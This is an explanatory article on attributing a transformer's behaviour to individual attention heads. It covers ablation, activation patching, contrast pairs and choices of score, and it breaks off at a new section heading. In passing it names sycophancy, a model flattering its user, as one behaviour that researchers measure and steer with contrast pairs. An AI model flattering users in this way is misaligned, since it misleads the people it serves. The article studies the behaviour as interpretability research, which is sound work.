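# Attributing a Transformer's Behaviour to Attention Heads, and Choosing an Intervention When No Few Heads Dominate

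## What an attention head contributes and what attribution measures

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers, each containing small parallel units called attention heads. Attention-head attribution scores every head in a model by how much it contributes to a chosen behaviour, such as naming the right city, refusing a harmful request or adding two times of day. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers use attribution to understand models, and also because a list of the heads behind a behaviour seems to show where one could change it.

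### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding is the start of a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector at each token position, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another.

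Each layer of the stack adds to the vector at each position twice. First, its attention layer moves information between positions. The vector at the last position starts out as only the embedding of "of", so information about the Eiffel Tower can reach it only through attention. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

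At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and "Rome" has a logit of 10, "Paris" is about 55 times as probable, just as it would be if the logits were 4 and 0.

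Since the layers only ever add to the stream, one can write the logits as a sum with one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, do:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(x_0 + \sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{\text{heads}} a_{l,h} + \sum_{\text{layers}} m_l\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding at the last position, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ adds there, $m_l$ is what that layer's MLP adds, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix.

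The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a factor that depends on the size of the whole vector, so the terms add up exactly only if that factor is fixed at its value from the run. The sum also holds for the standard architecture but not for every transformer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models in which each layer receives a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs, so a head's contribution would also depend on those weights.

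### How an attention layer splits into heads

A head works in three steps. It multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position up to the current one by a matrix $W_V^h$, which gives a much shorter "value" vector. It computes attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive numbers that sum to one and set how much position $i$ draws from each position $j$. And it takes the weighted sum:

$$z_h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

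Elhage and colleagues emphasize that an attention head uses separate matrices to compute which positions to draw on and what to carry over from them. These are separate computations, so a head could attend strongly to "Eiffel" and still carry over very little that bears on the answer.

The vector $z_h$ often has only 64 or 128 entries, so the layer needs an output matrix $W_O$ to get back to the width of the residual stream. The usual description stacks the $z_h$ of all heads on top of one another and multiplies the stack by $W_O$. But one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one for each head, and then

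$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} z_1\\ \vdots\\ z_H\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_h$$

This is block multiplication, so it is exact. Programmers prefer the stacked form because it runs faster, but the sum is more useful for attribution. Later work on single heads, such as *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), starts from the sum.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each $z_h$ has 128. Each head's block of $W_O$ is therefore a 4,096-by-128 matrix, so the head can change the residual stream only within a 128-dimensional subspace.

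Because a layer sums its heads' outputs, one can score and edit each head separately. Removing a head drops its term from the sum and leaves the contributions of the layer's other heads unchanged. Adding a vector $\theta$ to $z_h$ has the same effect as adding $W_O^h\theta$ to the residual stream at that point, so an edit to a head is a restricted edit to the stream.

The layers' contributions to the sum are not independent, because a head in layer 20 reads a stream that the heads in layer 3 have already altered. There is therefore more than one reasonable way to measure how much a head contributed.

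### Direct and total effects in a model with three heads

Suppose a toy model has heads A and B in its first layer and head C in its second. C reads what A adds to the residual stream but not what B adds. Attribution needs a *score*, a single number that represents the behaviour. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The table shows how much each part of the model adds to the score under different treatments of head A. The numbers are invented, and the model's MLP layers don't depend on the heads' outputs.

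| | Normal run | Zero A, hold the rest | Zero A, let C respond | Patch A, let C respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Embedding and MLPs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **4.0** | **3.0** | **1.5** | **−0.5** |

*Ablation* means replacing a head's output with zero, an average or some other uninformative value, and measuring the change in the score. The *direct effect* of A is the effect its output has on the score without passing through later layers. Ablating A while holding C's output fixed lowers the score by 1.0. The *total effect* also includes the response of later layers. When C loses its input from A, its own contribution falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so the score drops by 2.5 in total. The direct and total effects are equal for B (0.5) and for C (2.0) because nothing downstream depends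 on them.

The direct effects of the three heads sum to 3.5, which is the amount the heads contribute to the score. The total effects sum to 5.0 because they count the route from A through C twice, once for A and once for C, so they can't be read as shares of a whole.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the total and direct effects and applies them to whole layers. The total effect is measured by setting one variable to a new value and letting everything after it recompute, as an ordinary ablation does. The direct effect is measured by setting the same variable but resetting all the others to their values in the original run. Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the rescaling factor held fixed, approximates the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues also note that a component can have a direct effect on a prediction only at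 the position where the model makes that prediction. A head that acts only at the token "Tower" therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero on the prediction of the word after "of", even if the model would fail to produce the answer without that head.

The total effect of ablating a head can also be smaller than its direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this happens often, because later components partly make up for the loss.

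*Activation patching* replaces a head's output in one run with its output from a run on a contrasting prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of". In the last column of the table, A adds −1.0, C falls with it to −0.5, and the toy model ranks "Rome" higher. The score falls by 4.5, compared with 2.5 under ablation. The figures differ because zeroing compares what A added with nothing, while patching compares it with what A would have added for a different monument, so neither figure is the head's true contribution.

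### Concentrated and diffuse head profiles

Measuring every head in this way produces a *head profile*, the list of all heads' effects on one behaviour. The profile is *concentrated* if a few heads account for most of the effect and *diffuse* if many heads each account for a little. In a model with 1,024 heads, an effect of four logits might come from four heads that contribute one logit each, or from 400 heads that contribute a hundredth of a logit each. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a ranking of the top ten heads alone.

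Some profiles are concentrated in a few heads. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) studies Qwen3.5-4B, a model that takes both images and text, on questions whose answer depends on a small region of a picture. The study ranks the model's 128 full-attention heads by how strongly they attend to that region. Zeroing the top four lowers the score by 13.2 points more than zeroing four random heads from the same layers. In a separate forced-choice test with no written reasoning beforehand, removing eight heads selected with a probe lowers accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while removing random heads from matching layers leaves it at 52.6%. Without the random heads for comparison, the drop might only show that these layers are fragile.

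Similar behaviours can differ in how their effects are distributed across heads. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) screened three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One head dominated the effect for arithmetic in Qwen, while the effect for digit questions in Llama came from five heads together. In several of the Llama and Mistral cases Quirke audited, the distribution had a broad tail instead of a sharp peak.

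Older evidence is harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues recount early studies that removed a significant fraction of a model's heads without much harm to its performance. This result is equally consistent with few heads mattering and with many heads being able to substitute for one another.

### Carrying information, changing behaviour, and being the best place to intervene

Papers on attention heads tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

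- The head carries information about the behaviour.
- Changing the head changes the behaviour.
- The head is the best place to change the behaviour.

The usual evidence that a head carries information is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the head's output. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this difference in small models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could predict how deeply nested a position was, but deleting the directions they relied on had almost no effect. Masking a single attention link, the one to the bracket that the model had to match, made performance collapse.

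*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar result for whole layers. A probe decodes a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but intervening there has no effect, and interventions start to matter only near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 base conversations, so we can infer little from the specific layer numbers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the general warning that decodable information may not affect behaviour to Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and to Elazar and colleagues in 2021, who removed the information a probe had found and saw that the probe's accuracy need not track how important that information is for the task.

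Showing that a head affects a behaviour requires changing the head, by ablation, patching or an edit, and most attribution scores measure the effect of such a change. This supports a causal claim but leaves open what the head was doing. In Quirke's work on clock-time questions in Qwen, for example, ablating the five selected heads did far more damage to these questions than to any other family. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of that damage, and a probe could read task information from the selected heads. These results suggest that the leading head holds the instruction "add", but they do not establish it.

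Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a matching time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control source prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. The head was carrying over the general context of the prompt. A head can therefore matter for a behaviour, and contain readable information about it, without storing the specific thing an experimenter wants to edit.

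Measurements on one head alone cannot establish that it is the best place to intervene. That requires testing other heads, other components and wider edits, and comparing both the intended change and the side effects. There is reason to doubt such claims, because Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to randomly chosen heads were often as effective as the same kind of edit to heads selected by a probe.

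The comparative claim is still the one that matters in practice. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around finding the responsible components and then acting on them. Heads are attractive targets because they are small. One head of Alpaca-7B has about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 0.03% of the model, and changing its output means changing 128 numbers per token. Inference-time intervention, the method that Wang and Veitch re-examined, made a model's answers more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads, without retraining the model.

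If a few heads are responsible for a behaviour, editing only those heads might shift it and leave other behaviours mostly unchanged. If the effect is spread evenly over several hundred heads, sixteen of them account for only a few per cent of it, and editing all several hundred is hardly narrower than adding a vector to the residual stream.

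## Defining the behaviour, the prompts and the score

Before scoring any head, a researcher chooses which prompts show the behaviour, which prompts to compare them with, and which number to use as the score. These choices affect whether the scores are concentrated in a few heads or spread across many.

The usual teaching example is the indirect-object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) using GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates by filling in random names, places and objects. Their main score is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that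 size makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two prompts that elicit different behaviour but are otherwise as similar as possible. If a head's output is the same on both prompts, patching it from one run into the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on that head. Patching therefore detects only heads whose output differs between the two prompts.

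Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian translation picks out the components that handle the language of the prompt. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out those that deal with the landmark. They also list contrasts for the indirect-object task, which look like this when adapted to the sentence about Mary and John:

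| Contrasting prompt | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now "John", and it stands second instead of first |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now "John", but it still stands first |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice, so the task breaks down |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and no name occurs twice |

The contrast can determine which heads a researcher finds. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched every head over 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With the first contrast in the table and the logit difference as the score, they found one of the three name movers. When they replaced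 the two names in the opening clause with random ones, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, concludes that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. For example, if that prompt swaps in a random name, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

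Some studies add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a word swap is possible. On normal prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. A swap keeps this pattern and only exchanges the names' roles. Noise left 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject, so it had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

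The model also has to be able to do the task. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small answered 6% of simple multiple-choice questions correctly and none of the addition problems, so a head profile for addition would describe a behaviour the model doesn't have.

### A graded score for a one-word answer

An accuracy score depends heavily on what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task, and Mueller and colleagues report 92%. These studies differ in both their prompts and their standard for a correct answer. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate freely, so "Mary" has to outrank every other token, not only "John". GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of 49%, because a sentence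 ending in "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "his".

A more serious problem for attribution is that accuracy changes only when the answer flips. Suppose the score is 4.0 and four heads contribute 1.0 each. Removing any one of them leaves a score of 3.0, so the model still answers "Mary" and the measured effect of each head on accuracy is zero. On a prompt where the score starts at 0.5, removing any one of the four flips the answer, so each looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that accuracy can also make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, because it happened to push the model over the threshold. This is a particular danger with diffuse profiles.

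Accuracy can also miss a head that works against the right name. On the prompt "Mary and John … Mary", the model almost never answers "Mary", so patching can't make that error much rarer.

Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can fail to reveal heads that lower the score. GPT-2 small has two such heads on this task. In Zhang and Nanda's contrasting runs, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than that. One of the two heads reduced it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and both heads were detectable from the logit difference but not from probability.

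Probability also distorts the size of effects. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%. Raising the difference from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points, even though the head may have added the same vector both times. Since a head's output adds almost linearly to the logits, the logit difference measures the head's effect more closely. It also doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, which belongs to a different behaviour.

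The log-probability of the right answer is also graded, but it levels off once the model gives that answer most of the probability, and it can't separate a head that promotes "Mary" from one that promotes names in general. The logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls. On a contrasting prompt, the model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions can look like one that restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most where measures disagree, but they recommend checking the two answers separately.

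### Normalising an effect

A change of 1.4 logits is large on some prompts and small on others. Researchers therefore often express it as a fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

$$e = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{contrast}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{contrast}}}$$

This gives 0 for the contrasting run and 1 for the original. Suppose the original prompt scores 3.5 and the contrasting prompt scores −3.5. If copying one head's output from the original run into the contrasting run raises the score to −2.1, then $e = 1.4/7 = 0.2$, so that head alone has restored a fifth of the behaviour. A negative value means copying the head's output moved the score further from the original's, and values above 1 are possible.

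Papers differ in which result they count as zero. Wang and colleagues divide the altered model's score by the intact model's score, so their zero means that the model favours neither name. In the example, a patched score of 0 counts as 50% restored by the formula above but 0% by theirs. Mueller and colleagues set zero at the score of a model with every component ablated. Readers can't compare percentages across these papers without converting them to the same scale.

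The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the intact model scores 4.0 and the altered model 3.0 on one prompt, and they score 0.01 and 1.0 on another. The ratios of altered to intact score are 75% and 10,000%, which average to about 5,000%. Averaging the scores before dividing gives 2.0 divided by 2.005, or just under 100%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in real data. Wang and colleagues had averaged before dividing, and reported that a selected set of heads preserved 87% of the score. Dividing first gave substantially higher figures, which reached tens of thousands of per cent on some prompts. The figures were also consistently higher when the subject's name came first. A set of prompts should therefore contain both name orders in equal numbers, and a report should show the spread across prompts along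 with the mean.

### Scoring a long answer

No single token shows whether a model has flattered its user or written in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole responses instead. They built 50 contrast pairs for each of three behaviours:

- For refusal, "Instructions to plant a flower" against "Instructions to plant a bomb".
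- For sycophancy, a request to critique a haiku that the user claims to love, against the same request from a user who claims to hate it.
- For style, an instruction to answer a question in prose, against an instruction to answer it in verse.

The model first answers both prompts, which yields an original response $r_o$ and a contrasting response $r_c$. The researchers then run the original prompt $x$ again, patch one head with its output from the contrasting prompt, and measure how far the model now favours the contrasting response:

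$$S = \log p(r_c \mid x) - \log p(r_o \mid x)$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(r \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

To compute this, the researcher appends the fixed response to the prompt and runs the model once, without generating new text. That run gives the probability of every token in the response.

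If each response is a single token, $S$ is a logit difference, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and that term cancels when the two log-probabilities are subtracted. The sequence score thus extends the measure used for "Mary" and "John".

In the following example, the prompt asks what time is. The original response is "Time is change", and the contrasting response is "River without end". Each word is one token, and the probabilities are invented.

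| Run | "River without end" | "Time is change" | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose prompt | 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.001 | 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.20 | −5.30 |
| Prose prompt, one head patched | 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.005 | 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.16 | −3.47 |
| Verse prompt | 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.02 | 0.69 |

The patch raises the score by 1.83. The distance from the prose run to the verse run is 5.99, so the normalised effect is 0.31. The prose run serves as the zero point because it receives the patch. The formula of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues does not subtract the unpatched score. This doesn't affect the ranking of heads, because that score is the same for every head.

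The token "River" accounts for 1.39 of the 1.83 rise. Once the first words of a poem are in place, the model may well continue it whatever the head does, as with the last word in the table. A sequence score can therefore depend mostly on how a response opens, so plotting each token's contribution is worthwhile.

Length can also distort the score. Suppose a patch slightly damages the model in general, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.01. If the original response has 128 tokens and the contrasting one has 60, $S$ rises by 0.68 even though the patch has not made verse more likely. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used responses of about 128 tokens, which limits this problem. Dividing each response's summed log-probability by its number of tokens also helps, but the score then compares averages per token instead of the probabilities of whole responses.

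The score also depends on wording, since it counts only one particular poem. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) handles a similar problem by adding up the probabilities of a set of acceptable continuations for each reading of an idiom. That works for short continuations, but nobody can list every acceptable poem. Averaging over many pairs helps with accidents of phrasing but not with a confound that all the pairs share. In the haiku prompts, the words "love" and "hate" always mark the user's opinion, so the score can't distinguish a head that carries the opinion from one that carries the word. The refusal pairs have a different confound, because a refusal to explain how to plant a bomb may mention the bomb, and a head that carries only the topic would then also raise the score.

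Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated both responses with the model under study, choosing the most probable token at each step, and had a second model check that the responses differed in the intended way. Responses written by a human or another model may contain phrases that the model under study would hardly ever produce, and the score would then partly measure how a head affects unfamiliar text. Even with the model's own responses, a higher $S$ shows only that a fixed text has become more probable, so checking whether the model now writes in verse requires generating new responses.

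### Token positions

A head produces an output at every token position, so a researcher must also decide where to patch it. In the indirect-object task, some heads act at the second "John", where they detect that the name is a repeat, while the name movers act at the final "to". Patching only at the last position would miss the first group. Patching at all positions covers both groups, but it doesn't show which positions matter for each head. The choice also affects later tests. Miller and colleagues tested the heads that Wang and colleagues had selected, and got consistently lower figures when they ablated at every position instead of respecting the positions specified for each head.

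Patching position by position requires the two prompts to line up. If one name takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later word sits at a different position in the two runs. This is why Wang and colleagues used only single-token names. Long answers rarely line up, since the sixth word of a poem has no counterpart in a prose explanation. Contrast pairs that differ at a single token at least keep the prompt positions aligned.

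### Separate prompts for selecting and testing heads

The heads at the top of a ranking are there partly by luck. Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads has any effect, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest measurement will still be around 0.03. That head would appear to have an effect on the prompts used to select it, but its average effect on fresh prompts would be zero.

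A random split of the prompts is not enough if both halves share names and sentence templates. For the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues divided the templates, names, places and objects into four non-overlapping groups, one for finding components, one for tuning the method and two for testing. They also gave each original prompt a fixed contrasting prompt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark and kept these pairs so that every entry was tested on the same comparisons.

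Putting new names into the same sentences tests only a narrow version of the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", the average score fell from 3.55 to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the score was 3.64. For long answers, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested on the 50 prompts per behaviour they had used to select heads, and also on outside datasets. On the outside datasets, steering against sycophancy succeeded only 10–30% of the time.

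## Scoring one head at a time by reading, removing or replacing its output

Once the prompts and the score are fixed, a researcher can examine the heads one at a time. The simplest method only reads each head's output. The others change that output and run the model again. These methods measure different things and can rank the same heads differently.

### Reading a head's output

*Direct logit attribution* estimates a head's direct effect by reading the head's output. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt and saves the vector $a_h$ that each head adds at the last position. Each head's score is then a dot product:

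$$d_h = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})\cdot a_h}{\sigma}$$

Here $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix that produce the two names' logits, and $\sigma$ is the rescaling factor from the same run. One forward pass is enough to score every head, and the 144 dot products for GPT-2 small add almost no time.

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions, the difference between the two rows was (2, −1, 0), and a head wrote (0.5, −0.5, 3). With $\sigma = 1$, the head adds 1.0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 to the score. The 3 is the largest entry in the head's output, but it adds nothing to the score because that dimension doesn't distinguish "Mary" from "John". A later head might still use that entry.

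The method can also show what a head does, by projecting its output onto every token in the vocabulary. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions and read its heads this way. Many heads in the middle layers attended to one row, column or box, or to a group of three boxes. Their outputs lowered the logits of digits already there and raised the logits of missing digits.

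The method captures only direct effects, so it can miss very important heads. In the indirect-object task, four heads write a signal that determines which name later heads avoid, and these four matter because of their effect on the later heads.

The method also compares a head's output with zero. A head that favours "Mary" over "John" on every prompt gets a positive score whenever "Mary" is the answer, even though it doesn't help work out who received the drink. Averaging over prompts with many names in both roles largely cancels this effect.

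### Removing a head's output

Ablating a head gives its total effect. If $\tilde{a}_h$ is the value that replaces the head's output, the effect is the drop in the score:

$$\Delta_h = s(x) - s(x;\ a_h \leftarrow \tilde{a}_h)$$

Scoring every head by removing or replacing its output takes one forward pass per head and one for the intact model, or 145 per prompt for GPT-2 small. The main choice is what to put in place of the head's output.

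| Kind of ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | None |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts | One pass per prompt in the set, shared by all heads |
| Resample | The head's output on a randomly chosen prompt | One pass, shared by all heads |
| Counterfactual | The head's output on a matched contrasting prompt | One pass, shared by all heads |
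| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage | A separate training run for each head |

The best-known early result used zero ablation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human ones. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of the model that reads the English sentence, only eight changed the score significantly when removed, and four of those removals raised it. No single removal changed the score by more than 0.53 points.

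Michel and colleagues measured each head with all the others in place, so they concluded only that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that a gradient-based estimate ranked lowest, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads without noticeable harm, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, an early language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing more made performance drop sharply in both models. Most layers still worked with a single head, but leaving only one head in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

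These experiments also measured performance on a whole task. A head that matters only for the gender of French pronouns, for example, might hardly affect a BLEU score, so we can't tell from the result whether a narrower behaviour depends on a few heads.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues suggested this was one reason zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and they used mean ablation instead.

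Mean ablation needs a set of prompts to average over. Every prompt in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so a head's average output over those prompts still encodes that a name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore took the average over prompts with three unrelated names. They computed it separately for each sentence template, because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

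A head's average output may still be a vector that the head never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zeros and means take a model too far from activations it could have. Outputs from real prompts avoid this problem for the head itself, but they can be inconsistent with the rest of the run. If the substituted output encodes "Alice" as the repeated name in a sentence about Mary and John, the model may fail for reasons that have little to do with what the head normally contributes.

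Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage *spoofing* and distinguish it from *deletion*, the loss of the information that the head carried. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they look for the constant that leaves the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original's:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;\ a_h \leftarrow a),\ M(x)\big)$$

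$L$ measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. $a^*$ has no closed formula, so gradient descent approximates it, starting from the mean.

On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP layer did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove all information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the three older methods to spoofing. If they are right, spoofing causes most of the damage those methods measure.

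The method picks the least damaging constant, so small effects are guaranteed. Its ranking of components is better evidence in its favour, with a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. However, the constant is fitted to the task's prompts, so it can convey whatever they have in common, such as the fact that a name is repeated.

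### Replacing a head's output, in two directions

Activation patching can run in either direction. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $x'$ the contrasting one. One can *restore* the head, by copying its output from the original run into the contrasting run, or *corrupt* it, by copying in the opposite direction. The effect of restoring, $R_h$, is the normalised effect $e$ defined earlier. The effect of corrupting is the drop in the original run's score, as a fraction of the same distance:

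$$C_h = \frac{s(x) - s(x;\ a_h \leftarrow a_h(x'))}{s(x) - s(x')}$$

Many papers call restoring "denoising" and corrupting "noising", although neither requires random noise. Corrupting is the same as counterfactual ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring as testing whether a head is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting as testing whether it is necessary to maintain it.

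For each pair of prompts, each direction takes two passes to save the outputs and one more for every head. That is 146 passes per pair for GPT-2 small, and 513,000 passes in total for a model with 1,024 heads and a set of 500 pairs.

The two directions can give completely different results. Suppose heads A and B together determine the score, which is 1 in the original run and 0 in the contrasting run. The table shows the score after patching head A alone.

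| How A and B combine | Restore A in the contrasting run | Corrupt A in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the behaviour needs both | 0, so $R_A = 0$ | 0, so $C_A = 1$ |
| OR: either is enough | 1, so $R_A = 1$ | 1, so $C_A = 0$ |
| Sum: each adds half | 0.5, so $R_A = 0.5$ | 0.5, so $C_A = 0.5$ |

In the AND case, restoring A doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B still has its output from the contrasting prompt, but corrupting A is enough to break the behaviour. In the OR case, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A doesn't break it, because B still works. The same is true of B, so a researcher who only restored heads in the AND case, or only corrupted them in the OR case, would conclude that neither head matters.

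A single formula covers all three rows. Let A and B equal 1 when a head has its original output and 0 when it has the contrasting one, and write the score as

$$s = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB$$

Restoring A gives $\alpha$, and corrupting A gives $\alpha + \gamma$. The gap between the two is therefore $\gamma$, the part of the score that depends on the combination of heads. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for a sum. Real heads can fall anywhere in between. In a model with many heads, the gap is the sum of all the interactions that involve A.

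Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where one component depends on another, and OR structures where several components do the same job, as with backup heads. They illustrate the AND structure with a hypothetical mechanism for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later MLP layer responds to the combination. The contrasting prompts are random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, but restoring only the head in a run on random words doesn't recover it, because "Peace" is still missing.

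However, restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behaviour, since its saved output already reflects both words. A late component can look sufficient by itself because all the important information passed through it. When restoring picks out only heads in the last few layers, the important computation may have happened much earlier.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to the connections between components. Corrupting and restoring both find every member of additive groups. Corrupting also finds every member of AND groups but can miss members of OR groups, while restoring does the reverse. Most automated methods only corrupt, so they tend to leave out duplicates.

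Chen and colleagues propose running both corruption and restoration and comparing the results. A connection that appears only under corruption belongs to an AND group, one that appears only under restoration belongs to an OR group, and one that appears under both is additive. If the researcher sets a looser threshold for one than for the other, some additive connections will appear under only one, and the method will misclassify them.

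Restoring head outputs can provide strong evidence that a behaviour runs through a small set of heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a model with 208 heads, patterns of three words in which the third repeats the first. After ten examples the model completed a new pattern correctly 99% of the time, compared with 1% without examples. Copying the outputs of 16 heads at the last position from the ten-example run into the run without examples raised accuracy to 56%. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads from outside the set left accuracy below 1%.

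In a second version of the task, where the third word repeats the second, the same procedure raised accuracy from 8% to 73%. The prompt without examples was identical in the two versions, so the difference in the answers came entirely from the copied outputs. Much of the first behaviour remains unexplained, since 56% is well short of 99%. The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy the ten-example run would lose without these heads.

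### Isolating the route from one head to another

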